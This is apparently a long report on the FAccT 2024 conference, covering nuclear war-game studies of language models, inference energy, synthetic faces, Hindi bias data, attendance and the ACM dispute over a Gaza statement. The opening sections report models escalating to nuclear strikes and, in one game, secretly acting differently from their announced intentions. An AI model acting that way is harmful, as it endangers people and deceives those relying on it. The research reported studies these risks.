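GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, once justified a simulated nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The difference between its behavior and that of the finished GPT-4 suggests that safety training has a large effect, although the finished models still built up their armed forces in every scenario.

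The average score is a poor guide to danger. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score in the table even though it launched nuclear weapons, and GPT-4 scored twice as high without a single violent act. This is because the score adds up actions, and GPT-4 took about 760 per game to Llama-2-Chat's 250. A lot of posturing can outweigh a few attacks. The percentages are more informative, as is the finding that escalation came in sudden jumps, with some games' scores rising by more than half in one day. GPT-3.5 had the largest overall increase, from 10.15 to 26.02. (The paper calls this a rise of 256%, but it is 156%.)

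The 0.21% figure describes GPT-3.5's behavior in the simulation, not the chance that it would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The researchers gave the nations conflicting goals, made every action take effect immediately, and included nuclear attack in a menu of actions. Different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. It does support the claim that an off-the-shelf model will sometimes choose a nuclear attack in a game that began at peace, and that nobody can easily predict when, which is reason enough not to let one act alone. The evidence is weaker for a model that drafts options for a human commander, which is the more likely use, though Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials would approve its suggestions without much thought.

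The experiment also had no human players. The paper cites other war games in which people were more cautious. Max Lamparth, a co-author, later compared models directly with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive.

Payne's own study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are much stronger models. They played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises, and on each turn they announced an intention but could secretly do something else. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats provoked the other side more often than they made it back down, and no model conceded or withdrew. That last result may partly reflect the game's design, since every match had a winner and conceding made a loss likely. Deadlines also changed how the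 models played. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one.

The largest newer test uses single questions instead of a game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and almost all of these choices were threats. Two of the five possible answers were nuclear, so a model answering at random would have chosen one 40% of the time.

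More worryingly, when the researchers put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen's team can't tell whether that is bias or sound strategy, because the scenarios have no correct answers. Four of the team's seven members work for Scale AI, which, according to Rivera and colleagues, was developing military decision systems for the US government. But the findings are unfavorable to the technology, and the team explicitly declines to endorse any model for nuclear decisions.

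### The electricity behind each answer

Generative AI models use electricity even when they work as intended. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) measured the energy models consume when people use them, while most earlier research had measured the energy needed to train them.

They tested 88 models on ten tasks. Eighty were specialists, chosen for their popularity on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and eight were general-purpose models that can handle many tasks. Each one processed 1,000 examples from each dataset, ten times over, on the same type of rented Amazon server while software recorded the energy use. The averages for the specialist models varied enormously:

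| Task | Energy per 1,000 requests (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Sorting texts into categories | 0.002 |
| Sorting images into categories | 0.007 |
| Generating text | 0.047 |
| Summarising text | 0.049 |
| Writing captions for images | 0.063 |
| Generating images | 2.907 |

Charging a smartphone takes about 0.022 kWh. Generating an image used about an eighth of that energy on average, and half of it with the least efficient model. Sorting a thousand texts into categories used less than a tenth of it.

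The researchers then gave the general-purpose models three tasks that specialist models could also do. A small specialist model emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 requests when judging whether a review was positive or negative, while two of the larger general models emitted 2.66 and 4.67 grams, about 8 and 15 times as much. A specialist only has to choose between two labels, but a general model has to generate the word "positive" from its whole vocabulary. The gap was much smaller for summaries, which both kinds of model have to write, and came mostly from the general models' larger size. The abstract's claim that general models are "orders of magnitude more expensive" is therefore true only of the more extreme comparisons.

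Luccioni and colleagues also calculated how many requests a model must answer before they have used as much energy as its training. Training and adapting BLOOMz-7B, one of the general models, took about 59,257 kWh, and each request took about 0.0001 kWh, so the two would be equal after roughly 593 million requests. That is a lot for a research model, but a chatbot with ten million daily users would reach it in about two months even if each user asked only one question a day.

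These figures do not carry over to a commercial chatbot. The models wrote only ten tokens (words or parts of words) per text request, far fewer than in a normal chatbot answer, which makes the energy use per request look too low. The test also handled requests one at a time, while a busy service can process many together, and it counted the idle power of seven other chips in the server. Both of these make the energy use look too high. The comparison between tasks is more reliable than any single figure, and it supports the paper's practical advice to avoid a large generative model where a small specialized one will do.

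Using less energy per request would not necessarily reduce total consumption either. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a surge in American electricity demand from AI and argues that efficiency gains now go into more capable models instead of lower consumption. It also reports that companies put speed first when building data centres because they fear falling behind their competitors.

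### Artificial faces and missing consent

*Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024), one of the six papers that won awards in Rio, examines the use of synthetic data in models. Synthetic data is artificial material that stands in for real records, such as a computer-generated face in place of a photograph. It appeals to developers of facial recognition, who need huge numbers of varied faces and risk lawsuits if they collect them carelessly. The paper argues that synthetic data can hide both problems without solving them.

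One author had previously tested facial recognition systems under realistic conditions. Vendors advertise accuracy of 97% or more, but they often measure it on good photographs, while the police may have only a blurry frame from a security camera. The author degraded some photographs from a public collection of celebrity photographs and checked whether a system could still pick the right person out of a digital line-up. The collection lacked certain kinds of faces, so the author also generated new ones with commercial software from Synthesis AI.

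The software let users set age, race, hair and lighting. When the author asked for faces of random race, it returned mostly white ones, although the set looked varied at first glance and had equal numbers of men and women. It offered few variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its 100,000 faces all derive from 511 scans of real people, only 30 of whom were Black men. There were even fewer scans of Black women and several other groups. Adding thousands of hairstyles and expressions to those 30 men provides no information about how other Black men look. Whitney and Norman call this "diversity-washing".

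Their argument about consent builds on the model deletion orders that Nguyen described in her keynote. The FTC has usually won these orders by showing that a company deceived people about their data. If a company trains on artificial faces, there may be no deceived customer, and tracing which photographs were used for which model becomes much harder. Rite Aid trained its system on camera footage of shoppers who had not agreed to it. If it had used synthetic faces, the FTC would have had to rely entirely on showing that the system treated people unfairly, which in practice means waiting until it has done some harm.

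One could reply that synthetic faces are better for privacy, because a company that doesn't need its customers' photographs has no reason to take them. Whitney and Norman answer that synthetic faces still derive from real people, through either the photographs that trained the generator or the original scans. This is convincing for images scraped from the web, but less so if 511 volunteers knowingly agreed to a scan. The complaint is then that the people whom the system later identifies never had a say, which is reasonable but applies equally to facial recognition trained on real photographs.

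The paper argues from examples. It doesn't measure whether systems trained on synthetic faces make more mistakes, and it gives no case of a company that escaped an FTC order this way. The authors suggest that developers record where data came from, and that under-represented groups create synthetic data about themselves. They don't want to ban synthetic data, which they considered necessary for their own test.

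### Gender bias in Hindi

*Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Diddee and colleagues, 2024), another of the award-winning papers, found that synthetic text has similar limits. (The title puns on a Hindi proverb that asks whether wisdom is greater than a buffalo.) Developers need collections of sexist sentences to teach software to recognise gender bias, but most are in English. The team, largely from Microsoft Research and the Indian data company Karya, tried to build one in Hindi using the methods that had worked for English and a few other languages.

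Most of the team's methods for finding biased Hindi sentences failed. The team searched ten million Hindi sentences for those closest in meaning to 100 sexist English ones, but only 20% of the matches it checked were biased, perhaps because the sentences came from edited news sites. It also translated biased sentences from an English dataset and a Chinese one, and 24% of the English sentences and 33% of the Chinese ones still worked in Hindi. A program trained on the Chinese data flagged 343 of 7,340 YouTube comments as biased, but only 36% of the flagged comments the team checked were. Searching for adjectives that software associates with women found almost nothing.

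Translation often made the sentences stiff. For example, the software turned "teacher" into the formal "adhyapak", when people in conversation just say "teacher". The researchers also blame the amount of English online. Even the comments on Indian controversies were mostly in English, and many were abuse of one celebrity.

GPT-3.5 had a much higher yield, 92%, but this is the share of sentences that made sense in an Indian context, and the team didn't check how many were biased. The sentences were simple and repetitive, with little that was specific to India.

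The team therefore turned to Hindi speakers. It held a workshop in Lucknow, a large city in northern India, with 14 women aged 18 to 24, most of them university students, and an Indian charity that works on women's empowerment. Hindi has no exact word for "bias", only words closer to "discrimination" or "favouritism", so one aim was to agree on a definition, which the participants never quite managed. They had more success with an exercise about two frogs, describing the female as afraid and weak and the male as brave and curious, although some also called him stupid. By the end they had come up with more than 80 sentences that showed bias in everyday life.

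The fieldwork with rural women involved 15 women from low-income homes in the district of Kannauj, who did paid work on a phone app. Nearly all belonged to marginalised castes, and a third had not passed the tenth grade. Each woman saw 261 sets of four sentences and chose the most and the least biased sentence in each set. GPT-3.5 had written the sentences in English, and people had translated them into Hindi. The same method had worked well with urban workers.

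In Kannauj, the women's answers were close to random. Their agreement score was 0.08, where 0 means no more agreement than chance, and it rose to 0.11 after the team removed answers given in under 30 seconds. In 30% of cases they marked the same sentence as both most and least biased. In interviews, most said they hadn't understood the online training, and some found the sentences nonsensical. Native speakers who reviewed the material also found that about 30% of the sentences didn't fit life in rural India. Some mentioned cowboys, dating or Thanksgiving, and others had no clear meaning, such as "the country discovered new land".

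Hada and colleagues describe rural workers as an "additional challenge" for this kind of research, but their evidence points more to the sentences and the training. The study can't separate these causes, because the earlier urban workers judged different sentences. The samples were also tiny, and in most of the searches a single author decided whether a sentence was biased. The team didn't test whether any Hindi chatbot or translation service treats women unfairly, because it was still trying to collect the material for such a test. The Lucknow workshop produced the most natural examples, but it yielded only 80 sentences, compared with 1,000 in the English dataset the team used as its model.

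## Debates over the venue, participation and the Gaza statement

The Hindi study got its most natural examples of gender bias from the women who came to its workshop in Lucknow. FAccT's organisers similarly hoped to learn from new participants in Rio. In their call for CRAFT proposals, they wrote of "widening our community" and asked for views that the conference seldom heard, including Indigenous and Global South ones. People from Latin America ran a good share of the workshops but wrote very few of the papers.

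### Getting people to Rio

FAccT set separate registration prices for students and non-profits, for academics and officials, and for industry. People registering from countries that the ACM classes as "economically developing" paid much less. People in financial difficulty could apply for a fee waiver, and there were small grants for those with caring responsibilities or a poor internet connection.

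According to FAccT's *Registration fee waivers and travel grants* (2024), applicants for travel grants would hear by about 29 April whether they had one. They then had until 3 May to prove that they were coming, for example with a flight booking or a visa appointment. ACM rules barred any payment before the conference, so a doctoral student in Accra or La Paz might have had four days to book and then waited until after the trip to be reimbursed. This was an awkward design, since the people who most need a travel grant are the least able to pay for a flight to Brazil upfront. FAccT did promise to cover a lost booking if a grantee couldn't travel for reasons beyond their control and the airline wouldn't refund enough.

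Brazil's visa rules were an advantage of holding the conference in Rio. FAccT told attendees that citizens of the European Union and of many African, Asian and Central American countries could enter without a visa, and Brazil had just postponed a new visa requirement for Americans, Canadians and Australians. The previous edition was in Chicago, and the United States requires a visa for citizens of nearly every Latin American country. Some people who needed a Brazilian visa also needed a letter from an organisation in Brazil. The ACM, an American body, couldn't supply these letters, so Steibel's Institute for Technology and Society wrote them. FAccT refunded the registration fee if Brazil refused the visa.

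Online access was a weaker substitute for attending in person. The CRAFT call warned that support for remote speakers might not meet demand, and encouraged organisers to hold their sessions either entirely online or entirely in person. One social event, on digital education, held a session in Portuguese on Zoom on 4 June and another in Spanish at the hotel the next day. FAccT noted that the two groups would "not interact". Other socials included a panel of Latin American AI researchers and a picnic in Portuguese, Spanish and English for queer attendees.

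This describes what was offered, not how many people received a grant or how many of the five hundred attendees came from the region. The programme is better evidence of participation because it lists the people who spoke and wrote.

### Who ran the workshops and who wrote the papers

FAccT listed 22 CRAFT sessions, more than the 15 or so planned in the call. At least eight dealt with Latin America or had an organiser from an organisation there.

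Two of these sessions were about governments' use of algorithms. The Derechos Digitales session presented methods that civil society groups can use to examine a government's AI systems, and discussed how researchers and campaigners could work together on this. The other was a panel on public registers in which governments describe the automated systems they use and how those systems reach decisions. Juan David Gutiérrez of the Universidad de los Andes and colleagues from Chile, Mexico, Peru and Brazil planned to ask who uses these registers, what they cost to maintain and whether they make officials more accountable. The two topics are complementary, since campaigners can learn from a register that a system exists and then audit it to find out whether it works. But if officials decide for themselves what to list, they can leave systems out, a weakness similar to that of New York's hiring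 law.

Some sessions had local aims. Staff from the Institute for Technology and Society led one on generative AI and Brazilian copyright law, including the proposals then before Congress. Júlia Mendonça, Carla Rodrigues and Eduardo Mendonça presented a booklet for education departments on consulting pupils before a school adopts AI. Brazilian public schools have rules on democratic management, but the three argued that schools were adopting AI without analysing the risks or giving students a say. Another group, with members from Google, IBM and several universities, wanted to draft a code of ethics and licensing terms for research on Indigenous languages. Its organisers included Altaci Kokama of the Federal University of Amazonas.

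The papers are another matter. ACM FAccT's list of 175 accepted papers gives each author's institution. If a paper counts as Latin American when at least one author lists an institution in the region, there are five, or just under 3%:

| Subject | Institutions in Latin America | Institutions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the data features that lead to unequal results | University of Campinas, Brazil | France |
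| Gender bias in Brazilian court decisions | University of São Paulo and University of Campinas, Brazil | Germany |
| How online shops represent gender | University of Chile | Amazon in Israel |
| Transparency of digital advertising in Brazil | Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and Fluminense Federal University, Brazil | None |
| Arbitrary decisions in content moderation | University of São Paulo, Brazil | Harvard and Oxford |

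The last paper qualifies only because one author lists São Paulo alongside Oxford and Harvard. A sixth paper lists "ML Commons, Colombia" but does not qualify, because MLCommons is an international industry consortium. Only the advertising study came entirely from the region, and its authors had little distance to travel.

This method counts workplaces, so it misses Latin Americans at foreign universities. It also can't show whether meeting in Rio made a difference without the same count for earlier years. There is no obvious reason why it should have made much difference, since review is anonymous and a university with few researchers in this field one year will probably still have few when the conference is held nearby. The organisers could shape CRAFT much more directly, by asking for sessions about the region and choosing them.

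The two papers about Brazil show what local authors can add. *Gender Bias Detection in Court Decisions* brought together a law school and computer scientists to look for bias in judgments with software. Brazilian courts produce far more text than any team of lawyers could read, so a program that picked out suspect passages would be useful. But somebody first has to decide what counts as bias, a problem the Hindi researchers also met in Lucknow, and in a judgment that takes legal knowledge as well as fluent Portuguese.

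*Seeing through opacity* examined how much researchers in Brazil can find out about online advertising. Marie Santini, director of the NetLab research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, presented it on 5 June, as Campos da Silva reported in *ACM FACCT 2024* (2024). Outside researchers who want to know who is paying to reach Brazilian voters have to rely largely on what the platforms choose to disclose, which is a more concrete example of foreign control than most discussions of digital colonialism offer.

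### A conference in a hotel

The most direct criticism of how the conference treated its setting came from one of its own CRAFT sessions, "In Código of Hope" (*código* is Portuguese and Spanish for "code"). Its organisers, Arjun Subramonian, Evani Radiya-Dixit and Christina Chance, from two Californian universities, wrote that researchers connected to the Global South were burning out in a "Western-centric, neoliberal FAccT culture". The first of its two short panels asked how visitors should engage with local cultures when a conference is held in Brazil or elsewhere in the Global South. Brazilian activists were to advise on maintaining relationships with local communities. The session was scheduled at the same time as four others, so most attendees can't have heard the discussion.

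The conference was held in a hotel, where a visitor could easily spend four days among other visitors. In *What the FAccT?*, her newsletter about the week, Alix Dunn (2024) called it "a weird hotel" and found the event "kind of disorganised", despite the unpaid work of its volunteers. She also thought the academic presentations were dry. But she had an "amazing time" overall, and saw a much wider range of people than at her first FAccT in 2019. Dunn compared her piece to a Yelp review, and as one attendee's impressions it is weak evidence about the conference as a whole.

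Few published objections to the choice of Rio exist. Latin American participants, including NetLab, mostly put out short, positive notices about their own sessions. Data-Pop Alliance's *DPA Presents the “Feminist Futures”* lists FAccT as one of four "prestigious events" to host the group's workshop on feminism and AI, along with events in São Paulo and Curitiba and one online. For this group at least, FAccT was part of an existing series of events in Brazil. But the notices are weak evidence that local people were satisfied, since a group promoting its own workshop has little reason to complain about the host, and people who couldn't afford to come wouldn't have written one.

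FAccT's *Conference Accommodation* page for 2025 explains that the organisers chose the Athens Conservatory, a cultural venue, over a hotel, hoping to integrate the conference better into the city. They did not present this as a response to Rio. Attendees had to find their own rooms in high season, and most of the apartments that offered a discount were at least a 20-minute walk from the venue. For 2026, FAccT's *Guide to Montreal* again lists a hotel as the venue, the large Centre Sheraton downtown, with reduced rates there and in student residences.

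In the summer of 2025, Dudy and colleagues asked the FAccT community what it wanted from the conference. They started with 33 statements that six people had written with them at a session in Athens, and 128 people then voted online and added more statements. Voters broadly agreed that FAccT leaned towards the United States and the West, but were unsure what to do about it. Prices that vary by country had 68% support, although the Rio conference had already offered a version of them. One person wrote that FAccT should not keep meeting in places that require visas, and another replied that a strict rule would exclude places that could benefit from hosting.

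The most popular practical idea was to hold local meetups for people who can't get a visa. It won 71% of the votes, with none against. But the statement suggested meetups in the "EU/UK/Asia-Pacific", which leaves out Latin America and Africa, only a year after the Rio conference. The poll probably underrepresented those regions too. Its 128 voters were volunteers, equal to about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main online chat channel, and they had to take part in English.

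### AI safety and its critics

There was also friction over which harms deserve attention. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, wrote some of the Rio papers, including those on auditors' access and AI agents. Their field has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who think improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do now because so many people may live in it.

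Dunn described an ideological battle "simmering in the background" in Rio between effective altruists who treat harm as "an abstract numbers game" and activists and researchers who start from the experience of people whom technology has hurt. She clearly sided with the activists and researchers, but she also had probably her longest conversation ever with someone from AI safety, and found it very informative.

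"Better Utopias", the CRAFT session that da Hora led with Varon and Zimmermann, criticized longtermism and right-wing libertarianism, which the three argued guide the executives and investors who run the largest technology companies. In their view, these ideologies rest on "colonial world views" and pass off one narrow picture of the future as everybody's. They wanted participants to imagine other futures, drawing on feminist, antiracist and ecological thought.

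The FAccT Executive Committee had made a more practical case in a 2023 statement that more than 250 community members signed. The committee argued that researchers already knew a good deal about how to design, audit or resist AI systems, and called on policymakers to use that knowledge. Critics of AI safety often add that time legislatures spend on hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for people whom faulty systems have already denied jobs or benefits. They also suspect that talk of godlike machines flatters the companies that make them.

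AI safety researchers can answer that human extinction is permanent, while a city can fix a biased hiring tool next year. If the risk is even a few per cent, it threatens people in Recife as much as people in San Francisco, and waiting for documented victims would mean waiting too long. They can also defend the use of numbers, since counting is a way of making sure that a stranger in Mozambique matters as much as a neighbour. Dunn's complaint about numbers is also odd at FAccT, which grew out of workshops where computer scientists measured discrimination with statistics.

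"Better Utopias" treats effective altruism and "effective accelerationism" in its abstract as two branches of longtermism, even though accelerationists want to build AI as fast as possible and many effective altruists want to slow it down. A lot of effective altruist money also goes to malaria prevention and animal welfare, which have little to do with the distant future. The session's better argument is that even if the forecasts of catastrophe are right, a few companies and donors aren't entitled to decide how everyone should respond.

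Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. People who put the chance near zero naturally see the work as a distraction. The two sides are closer on policy than in their rhetoric, since an auditor with deep access to a model can look for both racial bias and dangerous hidden abilities. They compete more directly for funding and politicians' attention.

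### The statement on Israel and Gaza

The most serious dispute of the year was between FAccT and the ACM. On 18 April 2024, FAccT's Executive Committee, which runs the conference from year to year, received a request for a statement about Gaza, where Israel had been fighting since the Hamas attacks of October 2023. The main account of what followed is the committee's own, posted on FAccT's website.

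ACM FAccT had published a similar statement in November 2022, in which the committee and the 2023 general chairs addressed the repression of protests in Iran and the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. The statement condemned "brutal crackdowns" by the Iranian authorities and described drone attacks on civilians in Tigray, including one on a kindergarten. It connected both to FAccT's subject by discussing facial recognition, internet shutdowns and the failures of social media companies.

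On 24 May 2024 the committee released a statement on AI warfare. It drew private and public criticism, and four days later the committee withdrew it, apologised and added a call for an end to the Israeli invasion of Gaza. The addition suggests that at least some critics found the first version too weak.

The next day, 29 May, the ACM told the committee that ACM policy did not allow conferences to make public statements like these, and instructed it to take down any that broke the policy. On 1 June, two days before the conference opened, the committee added a note that its statements did not represent the ACM's views, but left the statement up. During the dispute, the second panel of "In Código of Hope" was due to discuss direct action against injustices, "including the genocides in Palestine, Congo, and Sudan".

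On 3 July a committee member met Vicki Hanson, the ACM's chief executive, to try to settle the matter. Hanson said FAccT would have to take the statement down before the ACM would approve a 2025 edition.

The ACM's stated reason, according to the committee, was that its policy forbade such statements. The committee links to a sentence in the current policy that begins "In general, ACM and its" and ends "has appropriate standing or expertise", so the rule seems to depend partly on whether a body is qualified to speak on the subject. That would be an ordinary rule for a professional society. A computing conference has some expertise on AI in warfare, but no special authority on whether a war should end. A sponsor may also worry that readers will mistake a conference's views for the sponsor's, but the ACM still wanted the statement removed after the note of 1 June had addressed this.

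The committee complained mostly about procedure. Nobody had told it that the ACM was considering a policy on public statements, or that it had adopted one. The committee said the original version, in force in May, "clearly did not apply" to individual conferences. The ACM amended the policy to cover them on 21 June, more than three weeks after first invoking it. The committee documents the original policy with a link to a copy of the ACM's web page saved on 2 April, before anyone asked for a statement on Gaza. The ACM therefore did not create the policy to suppress this statement, but the amendment looks very much like a response to it.

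The more serious accusation was "viewpoint discrimination", meaning that the ACM objected to what the statement said and not just to FAccT making one. The committee put this cautiously, writing that there was "some evidence" for it and that it could not see how the ACM had reached its decision. The 2022 statement is the best support for the charge. It also took sides in political conflicts and is still on FAccT's website, yet Hanson's July condition concerned only Israel and Gaza. The ACM could reply that the earlier statement said much more about technology and did not call for an end to a particular military campaign. That difference is real, but it is fairly weak grounds for threatening a whole conference. Alternatively, the ACM may have acted on the statement that drew complaints and never thought about the older one, which would be inconsistent but not a judgement on the committee's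 views.

The committee gave way and, with the approval of FAccT's Steering Committee, replaced the statement with its report on the dispute. FAccT's strategic plan commits it to independent governance, but the 2025 conference couldn't happen without the ACM, which the committee also described as a "generous and effective supporter". The committee also decided to write to the ACM's council about how the society had introduced and applied the policy, and to form a group to settle FAccT's own rules on public statements. The Steering Committee would later discuss whether FAccT should become independent or find another legal sponsor.

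The Athens conference went ahead in June 2025, and the ACM promoted it in a press release, *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). The 2026 edition in Montréal was also an ACM conference.
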